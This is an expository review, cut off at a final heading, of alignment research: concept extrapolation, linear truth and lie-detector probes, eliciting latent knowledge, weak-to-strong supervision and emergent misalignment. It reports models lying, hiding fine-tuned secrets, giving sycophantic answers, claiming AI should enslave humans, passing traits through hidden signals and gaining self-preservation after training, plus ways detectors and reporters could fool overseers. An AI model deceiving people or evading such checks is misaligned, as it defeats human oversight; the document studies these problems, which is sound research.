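Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, propose *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They start from the idea that most human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. When those features stop occurring together, it is no longer clear how the concept applies, which they call *model splintering*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI that used this definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

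*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the usual illustration. Suppose every labelled photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would label every photograph correctly. The method learns both classifiers, and a person then labels a photograph of a cow in the desert. That label identifies the classifier the designers intended.

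Training several networks in the ordinary way doesn't produce this pair, because each network tends to learn the simpler feature. Lee and colleagues therefore use a network with two final layers, called heads, and a collection of unlabelled photographs in which animal and background do not always match. Leaving out an optional term that stops a head from giving every photograph the same label, training minimises

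(errors of both heads on the labelled photographs) + λ · I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂)

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, λ sets the weight of the second term, and I is the *mutual information*, or how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 for each combination of animal and background. If both heads read the background, they always agree, and I is one bit. If one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, I is still one bit, because both are using the same feature. If one reads the animal and the other the background, they agree on 50 photographs and disagree on 50. Neither head's answers then reveal anything about the other's, so I is zero.

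Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with every mismatched bird removed from the labelled images. Two networks trained in the ordinary way scored 34.8% in the worst group, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. The new method scored 82.4%. With four labelled images from the new conditions, it did better than last-layer retraining did with 128. It was weaker on the ordinary version of the celebrity portraits, scoring 55.0% in the worst group. Just Train Twice scored 81.1% there when its developers used proxy labels to choose its settings, and 40.6% when they had no such labels.

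### The coin again

Armstrong and colleagues applied concept extrapolation to CoinRun. Their agent first trained with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, without reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. Their algorithm used these images to produce two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each reward and say which was intended, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen one. A cautious version worked without a human answer and pursued the average of the two rewards.

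| Agent | What it had from the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | Nothing | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| Cautious agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent with the chosen reward | Images without rewards and one human choice | 71.70% |

The agent's lead over random rightward moves grew from 3.6 to 16.2 percentage points. In one level it turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent had left behind. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. We can't tell how many of those misses were avoidable without a comparison agent trained on the true reward in the same levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues report results from only one game, so their claim that it could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation goes well beyond the evidence.

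### Is the right candidate on the list?

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that, in the method of Lee and colleagues and a similar one, a person can choose the intended classifier in the second stage only if the first stage produced it.

The success of the first stage depends heavily on the unlabelled data. If 80 of the 100 unlabelled photographs showed the usual pairings, the animal head and the background head would agree on 80 of them, and their mutual information, I, would be about 0.28 bits instead of zero. Training could then select some other pair of rules, such as one that blends animal and background. The second method searches for candidates that disagree completely, so it works best when every unlabelled photograph breaks the usual pairing. In experiments with pairs of images, accuracy fell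 by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of usual and unusual pairings did not suit the method.

The results also depend on the network's design and earlier training. On standard tests, including Waterbirds, the second-best combination scored up to 20 points lower than the best. Benoit and colleagues could alter the unlabelled data so that one design learned the intended rule while another did no better than guessing, and could then reverse the result. Using more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve the results.

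Checking the correct labels for photographs on which two heads disagree can help designers notice, before they choose a head, that neither has learned the intended rule. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one head is right on each of these photographs. A head that has learned the intended rule should be right on nearly all of them. If each head is right on only about half, probably neither has learned it. This check doesn't identify the intended rule.

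### Too many candidates

More than two rules will usually fit the data. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong discusses images that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would be enough to sort the images. Armstrong says unlabelled data narrow the choice. If they include many images of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit, because those are the features that no longer match.

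That reply works for features that have already diverged from the intended one. A feature that first diverges next year will not be among this year's candidates, so someone would have to repeat the process as conditions change. Franklin and colleagues accept this and call continued retraining essential.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised the stranger possibility that someone who wants a high bank balance might want it only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and want a low balance after that. The person's behaviour so far would fit both goals. Armstrong would ignore such sudden reversals unless the person's behaviour gave some evidence for them, just as scientists ignore theories in which the laws of nature change at some future date. The designers add this inductive bias deliberately, and most people would share it.

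When several reasonable candidate goals remain, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture, such as the sum of their logarithms. Suppose a machine divides ten hours between two goals and earns one point per hour on each. Spending all ten hours on one goal makes the other's logarithm minus infinity, while an even split gives the highest total. Mixing works poorly if the candidates are directly opposed, since the average of a reward and its exact opposite is zero whatever the machine does. Armstrong acknowledges the problem and told AXRP that the mixture is "more a placeholder than a full method".

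### A new name for robustness?

Much of this resembles established work on distribution shift, and Franklin and colleagues describe model splintering as a variation of out-of-distribution behaviour. Most earlier methods, however, return a single classifier, and Lee and colleagues argue that no such method can settle a case where two rules fit the labelled data equally well. Keeping several candidates makes the ambiguity visible and lets a person resolve it. This approach belongs to a family of methods called *diversification*, which includes the work of Lee and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues place their algorithm in the same family and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied the approach to reinforcement learning before.

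The stronger reply is that people have not yet settled what some concepts should cover. Work on distribution shift normally assumes that the right labels exist and stay the same, as they do for cows and camels. But when doctors moved from the stopped heart to brain death, they had to decide what the word "death" should cover. Armstrong's example is the principle that "all men are created equal", which was later extended to votes for women, further than its writers had intended. In such cases people may disagree about which interpretation is right, or may not know until they have thought about it. The experiments with coins, birds and portraits all used concepts on which people already agree, so they tested only what concept extrapolation shares with ordinary robustness.

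## Truth detectors that reverse on negated sentences

Some researchers have searched the numbers a language model computes internally for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, hoping to detect when a model's answer is false even though the model has the information to give a better one. Such a detector is itself a learned concept, so it can learn a proxy for truth, just as the Waterbirds network learned to rely on water in the background.

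### Probes and their scores

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activations*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists without changing the language model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace the method to Alain and Bengio, who first used it on image networks.

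The probes that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained have the form

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the list of activations for a statement, μ is the average list over the training statements, and w holds one weight for each number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the weighted sum into a probability. The weights point in some direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which researchers call a *truth direction*. Poulis and colleagues read the activations at the full stop, because a token's activations can draw on everything before it.

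The usual score for a probe is the *AUROC*, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study. Here it is how often the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing again gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

### Cities that are not in France

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on 1,116 plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. On new statements of the same kind, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored true statements lower than false ones. Probes in the middle layers ranked the negated statements well.

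A likely proxy is whether the city and the country belong together, which is the same as truth for plain statements and the opposite of truth for negated ones. The word "not" could not produce the reversal by itself, because every negated statement contains it and a probe that responded only to that word would give them all the same score.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a way to separate truth from such a proxy. It takes the average activations for each kind of statement and calculates two differences:

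t_A = (average for true plain statements) − (average for false plain statements)

t_N = (average for true negated statements) − (average for false negated statements)

The sum t_A + t_N gives a *general direction*, which points towards truth in both plain and negated statements. The difference t_A − t_N gives a *polarity direction*, which points towards truth in plain statements and away from it in negated ones.

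To see how one probe can mix the two, suppose a layer holds just two numbers. The first is +a if the city and country match and −a if they don't. The second is +b if the statement is true and −b if it is false. A probe that uses t_A/2 has the weights a and b.

| Statement | Match | Truth | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | +a | +b | a² + b² |
| Plain, false | −a | −b | −(a² + b²) |
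| Negated, true | −a | +b | b² − a² |
| Negated, false | +a | −b | a² − b² |

The probe is always right on plain statements. On negated statements, it is always wrong if a is larger than b and always right if b is larger, so a slight change in their relative strength can move the AUROC from 0 to 1.

The measurements from Llama are consistent with this example. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. The switch may be more gradual than in the example, because real activations are noisier and Poulis and colleagues did not set their probes' weights by averaging. Still, probes trained on the same statements learned different concepts at different layers.

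### Why zero says more than one half

A probe that scores 0 would be perfect if its answers were reversed, so it must be responding to something closely correlated with truth. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because even with only five true and five false statements, random scores would rank every pair backwards about once in 252 tries, and this test set had 478 statements. Whatever the probe responds to was correlated with truth in one direction in training and in the opposite direction in the test, so it is a proxy for truth.

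An AUROC of 0.5 may mean that the activations contain no usable information about truth, or that the probe uses a proxy unrelated to truth in the new statements. A complete reversal on negated statements can also produce this score. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, and the probe detects only whether the city and country match. Given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe ranks them correctly if both are plain (a quarter of pairs), incorrectly if both are negated (a quarter), and equally if one is plain and the other negated (half). A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Averaging concealed the errors of the invented shop's colour classifier in the same way.

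### An earlier warning

Researchers had known for several years that negation caused trouble. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two ways of reading a model's beliefs from its activations, one using labelled statements and one needing no labels. Their online summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, reports that both failed basic tests of generalisation on LLaMA 30B. They went on to argue that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs. One difficulty is that labels cannot separate truth from another feature that matches it throughout the training set. (Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that models lack beliefs, and they rejected several arguments that models cannot have any.)

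The obvious remedy is to train on statements together with their opposites, which supplies cases that separate truth from features that correlate with it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that this improved generalisation. It also tested whether truth directions merely track how likely a text is. Probes trained to recognise likely text did well on Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where likely text tended to be false. *Truth is universal* described truth using a general direction and a polarity direction together. It proposed a classifier that takes negation into account, and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. Poulis and colleagues argue that this two-direction arrangement is a stage in the model's processing, since it came from layer 12, where the two directions happen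 to be about equally strong.

### One truth direction or several?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failure on negated statements to weak models, not to the probes themselves. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
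| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models clearly did better, although any score above 0.5 counted as success. The comparison used one layer per model, again layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so some of that model's failures may reflect the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues also checked that their probes were not finding patterns that any network would contain. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

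Moving to a different kind of task is harder for a truth detector than handling a negated sentence, which changes little except the word "not". In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three models and seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. They compared the probes' directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5. Probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, scored above 0.7, and probes trained on one worked well on the other. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

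The findings disagree partly because the studies tested different things. Azizian and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the model's own answer was right, whereas Poulis and Bao gave their models ready-made statements. A sign that a model is about to make an arithmetic mistake need not resemble a sign that it has read a false sentence about Paris.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models contain both general and narrow truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In *sycophantic* lies, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In *expectation-inverted* lies, the prompt asked the model to pretend to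 be dishonest, so a true statement went against the request. A probe trained on all five types and both kinds of lie did well on every one.

Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. However, a probe can work in every domain without having found anything the domains share. If each domain had its own direction, at right angles to the rest, the sum of those directions would also work in each domain. Azizian and colleagues found something similar, in that the sum of their seven separate probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. Success on a domain left out of training would be better evidence of a shared direction, and their probes did poorly on that test.

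The same caution applies to Ying and colleagues' explanation of which probes transfer. For probes A and B, they replaced ordinary cosine similarity with

(w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

where Σ records how the activations vary together in the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary measure. But the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B, trained on that domain, separates it almost perfectly, then any probe whose scores closely follow B's will also do well. The close fit is therefore partly a matter of arithmetic.

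Later training can move the directions apart. Probes trained on the other types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the 70B model was trained to be a chatbot, and 0.62 afterwards. The difficulty of a statement also matters. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model can check two cities one at a time, but with five it has to keep count. Its activations separated true statements from false ones in both cases, but along different directions.

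### Separating the kinds of change

Two datasets usually differ in many ways at once, so a failure to transfer does not show which difference caused it. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed one thing at a time. They had a language model rewrite each of 500 medical exam questions as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. For each of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they then trained probes on the textbook versions.

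| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Question source, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Question source, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probes' performance dropped more on a new exam than on a new branch of medicine. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the original exam and found that format did not explain the drop. They suggest that the probes partly relied on the structure of a dataset, much as the pneumonia network partly relied on signs of which hospital an image came from. The study does not identify which feature of the exam the probes used.

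Truth probes can also fail on statements that are neither true nor false, which tests using only true and false statements miss. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) gave 16 models statements they had written about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary two-way probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even though they were allowed to give no verdict when the evidence did not clearly favour one label.

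Even if claims about a nonexistent city count as false, the probes were still wrong to label some of them true. Training with "neither" as a third label worked much better, including on new subjects, and the resulting directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. An AUROC on true and false statements measures only how a probe ranks those two groups, so it doesn't show how the probe classifies other statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names may be an imperfect substitute for real facts that a model has never learned.

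### When the false answer is the obedient one

A lie detector can end up detecting disobedience instead of lying, because developers train chatbots to be honest and a chatbot that lies is usually also disobeying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates the two in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it.

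Eight of nine probes based on earlier work scored below 0.5 on Llama 3.3 70B, and five of those scored about 0.1 or less. They had largely learned to detect obedience. The ninth scored 0.956, but it seems to be reversed in general, since it scored 0 on another of the researchers' tests.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. In those examples, the true answer is the disobedient one. The new probe scored 1.000 on this test and on two others, which is unsurprising because the researchers had designed its training data with such proxies in mind. A better test used answers given in character, for instance by a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play the character, and the new probe scored 0.976.

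One earlier probe, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads a model's activations as the model answers whether it has just lied. With a newer model, Gemma 4, the probe did almost perfectly on all three proxy tests but scored only 0.171 on the answers given in character. It was probably detecting another proxy that nobody has identified.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models that they had told to lie, and all four tended to work better on more capable models. They also fine-tuned 13 models to keep secrets. One used feminine grammar when it wrote French for a user, because it had learned that the user was female, but denied having any information about the user's gender. On these models, the detectors that used activations or the probabilities of answers fell from a median *balanced accuracy* of 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. (Balanced accuracy is the average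 of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.)

A language model that read the secret-keepers' written reasoning did better, scoring 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen secret-keepers that stated their secrets in that reasoning. The other detectors fell towards chance instead of reversing, so their scores alone do not show whether they had followed a proxy or found no usable signal.

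### What a person would believe

The researchers knew the right answers in all these tests, so they could write statements on which truth and the proxy differ. They could not do that if the proxy were what the labelers would believe.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case in a thought experiment. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent what happened. The designers therefore train a *reporter* to read the predictor's internal numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

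People can label only the cases they understand, so the reporter trains on those. At least two reporters would answer every one of them correctly:

- The *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's numbers and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and seeing the actions, and gives that answer.

An honest reporter and a human simulator give different answers only when a person would be fooled, which is exactly when the designers need the reporter. One remedy is to have people stage tricks and label the results themselves, since they know what they did. But a human simulator could then imitate a more careful observer who checks for every trick people know, and it would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

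Christiano and colleagues give reasons to expect either reporter. The direct translator may be simpler, because it only has to locate a few concepts, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. The translator may also be faster, because the predictor has already computed what happened. But a model of human reasoning has a fixed size, whereas translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows and works less like a person. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, for example, the translator would have to identify which of them make up a diamond.

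Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator an advantage over the direct translator, because the simulator can reproduce them. The size of this advantage follows from Marty and colleagues' formula for the shortest description of a dataset. Suppose people mislabel 1% of cases in a predictable way, and the simulator takes a million more bits to state than the translator. If the translator gives the true answer 99% confidence, it needs about 0.08 extra bits per label on average, while the simulator needs none because it predicts every label. The simulator therefore becomes the shorter description after about 12 million labels. If the mistakes were random, the simulator could not predict them either, and more labels would not give it an advantage.

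Christiano and colleagues also looked for training penalties that would rule out the human simulator, and found a counterexample to each. One penalty favours a reporter that uses numbers the predictor computes early, before it has worked out the final video. This penalty can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. The tampering determines what people will believe before the thief's decision determines what happens to the diamond, so a reporter could answer early by reporting what people will believe.

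Other researchers later proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also gives a counterexample to this proposal. A reporter could use the predictor's numbers as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

These arguments show that a human simulator could arise, but not that one is likely to. Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for worst cases and ran no experiments. One test by von Klinski and colleagues is loosely related to the problem. They gave the model a character with a false private belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and checked whether probes followed the belief or the truth. Three of the earlier probes scored a perfect 1.000, which means they followed the truth. But the researchers knew that 7 × 6 is 42, so the test does not show what a probe would do if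 its makers shared the mistake.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers can stage a smaller version of this problem by putting a weak model in the human's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, then measured how far the student surpassed its supervisor:

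(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would recover none of it.

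On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% with an added training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. Larger students' answers also matched the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students' did. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

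Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with human supervisors is uncertain. GPT-4 may have trouble imitating a weak model's errors, but strong models may easily imitate human errors because they were trained on vast amounts of human writing. By the calculation above, a supervisor's mistakes are harmful to the extent that the student can predict them.

Work from 2025 suggests that how much a student gains from a supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from supervisors whose errors differed from their own. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei studied supervisors trained on data in which one group was rare, as waterbirds on land are in the Waterbirds dataset. In their analysis, the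 student's advantage shrinks as the rare group's share of the student's training data differs more from its share of the supervisor's.

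## Language models that learn more than the training examples show

Fine-tuning, unlike training a truth probe, changes the language model itself. Developers often use it to teach one narrow task, expecting the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same. Sometimes the model learns the task but also changes in ways that no training example demonstrated.

### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

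The researchers then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology, or giving illegal advice. The original GPT-4o never did. (Another copy of GPT-4o rated the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones.) They call this effect *emergent misalignment*, and they ran several controls to find its cause.

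| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning | Harmful 20% of the time |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, after the user had asked for flaws | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No similar effect, but the model obeys harmful requests |
| Number sequences from a GPT-4o told to be evil | Harmful more often when the question's format resembles the training data |
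| Number sequences from an ordinary GPT-4o | Harmful never or almost never |

The control in which the user asked for flaws is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the request differed. Insecure code alone therefore does not cause the broad change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intention the answers seem to reveal. The researchers had removed the instruction to be evil from the number-sequence data, but the sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911.

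The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. It also appeared in a *base model*, which is trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so a developer's safety training can't be the whole cause.

### Old names for birds

The extra behaviour is not always harmful. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds. According to Terry (2026) in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, the model then acted as if it came from that century in other contexts too.

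In both experiments, a narrow concept and a broad one fit every training example. The bird data fit "use old names for birds" and also "answer as a person in the nineteenth century would". The coding data fit "put flaws in code" and also "harm the user". The concepts in each pair lead to different answers only on subjects that the training data didn't cover, so any question about such a subject is a distinguishing situation.

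The invented shop's colour classifier ignored shape, but this model learned a broad concept that includes the narrow one. It therefore still does what its training examples show, and a test on new coding tasks would find nothing unexpected.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applies the same distinction to models' descriptions of themselves. One model had learned to use old German names for cities. A narrow description of its behaviour is that it writes "Danzig" instead of "Gdańsk". A broad description, that it volunteers German nationalist and imperial-era history, was also accurate, because the model did this in conversations not about city names.

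It is less clear why training favours the broad concept. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog summary of research on emergent misalignment, reports that the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and is more robust to small disturbances. The preference for the general solution would then be an inductive bias of these models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fit the training data as well and was less misaligned elsewhere. They tested only one narrow dataset, so there may still be a narrow solution that ordinary training rarely reaches.

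### Characters the model already knows

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose an explanation that they call the *persona selection model*. A language model first trains on a vast amount of text by many kinds of people, and it learns to imitate many characters. Later training mostly changes how likely the model is to act as each one. In the notation of probability,

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

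so a character becomes more likely if it was plausible beforehand and would have produced the training examples.

Suppose the odds start at a million to one in favour of a helpful assistant over a malicious one, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to slip a flaw into someone's code. Each example of flawed code shifts the odds tenfold towards the malicious assistant, so six examples make them even. If the user asked for the flaw, a helpful assistant would be just as likely to supply it, so the odds don't change. This matches the control, in which the same code had no broad effect when the user requested it.

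The calculation also shows that the account needs an extra assumption. A character who sabotages code but is otherwise kind is as likely to produce the training examples as the malicious character, so no number of examples changes the odds between them. The account works only if the model initially assigned a higher probability to general malice than to this specialised habit. That seems reasonable for a model trained on human writing.

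Some evidence for this account comes from the models' internal activity. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity. Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which then appears when the model answers questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have raised or lowered misalignment by adding or subtracting directions in the models' activity that correspond to character traits. The result with the base model also fits the account, in which the characters come from the first stage of training.

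Insecure-code models gave harmful answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code. This included models that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions. A change of character alone would not predict this, unless the character depends on the format.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A person reading those sequences would have no reason to think of a malicious character, so the visible content of the examples cannot fully explain what the model learned.

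### Sports teams and politics

Terry tested a prediction that the persona account seems to support. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, on about 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

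He asked both models to rate their support for nine things, such as abortion and immigration, from 0 to 9. Their answers were usually similar to each other but often differed substantially from the original model's. The differences had no clear political direction. Both models supported gun rights and abortion more than the original did, and they often gave the US immigration enforcement agency 0, where the original gave it 5.

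The two datasets may have taught a concept unrelated to region. Every example showed an assistant stating a personal preference, whereas the original model usually says it has none. "Have strong opinions" fits all the examples in both datasets. Terry considers this as one possible explanation, and it would explain why the two models are similar.

The models may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked for reasons, one model's answer for its rating of 9 for abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The study used one training run per dataset, which isn't enough to separate these explanations. But it shows that a plausible guess about the broad concept can be wrong, even when the examples are simple enough to read in a few minutes.

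### Twenty-four traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied the spread more systematically. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, and trained three models towards each trait in turn. After each run they measured all the traits. *Spillover* from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = (score on B after training for A) − (score on B before).

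To get the score, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses B. Each rating *s* then becomes

ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s))

and the researchers average these values and divide by their standard deviation. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 59 adds 0.36 before the division, while a rise from 90 to 99 adds 2.04. Without this step, a trait that was already near its maximum would seem hardly to change.

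For the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 example answers per trait, then checked how well various forecasts ranked the resulting spillovers. A rank correlation of 1 means a forecast put them in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than a random order.

| Forecast of spillover from fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
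| Asking the same model, in its instructions, to show trait A | 0.58 |
| Average effect on B of training for all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for trait A on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The effect of training for B on A | 0.18 |

Running the same training on another model gave the best forecast. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the tests for every trait but not the results, did only half as well. It also did worse than a forecast that ignored which trait the training was for, which scored 0.58.

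That simple forecast worked because much of the change was the same whatever the researchers trained the models to do. They call this common part *drift*. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version. Fine-tuning seems to have partly undone the training that made it an assistant. Some of the spread may therefore come from losing an old concept rather than learning a new, broader one.

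Training for desirable traits sometimes had undesirable effects. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests in all three models, by 0.84 on average. In humans, we would expect the opposite, since cooperative people tend to be considerate. Perhaps the models learned something like "go along with what others want", which would lead them both to cooperate and to comply with harmful requests. Drift probably contributed too, because training Qwen3.5-9B for other traits raised its compliance by 0.56 on average. Training models to claim that they were sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10.

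Hunter and colleagues consider the persona account "directionally correct". The same three groups of traits appeared in every model, and one of them combined narcissism, power-seeking and flattery, much as a human personality might. However, fine-tuning a model for a trait affected its other traits differently than reinforcement learning for the same trait did, which the account does not explain. The researchers ran each combination once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their example answers also inevitably expressed more than one trait, so a model could have learned part of the "spillover" directly from them.

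### One trait, many subjects

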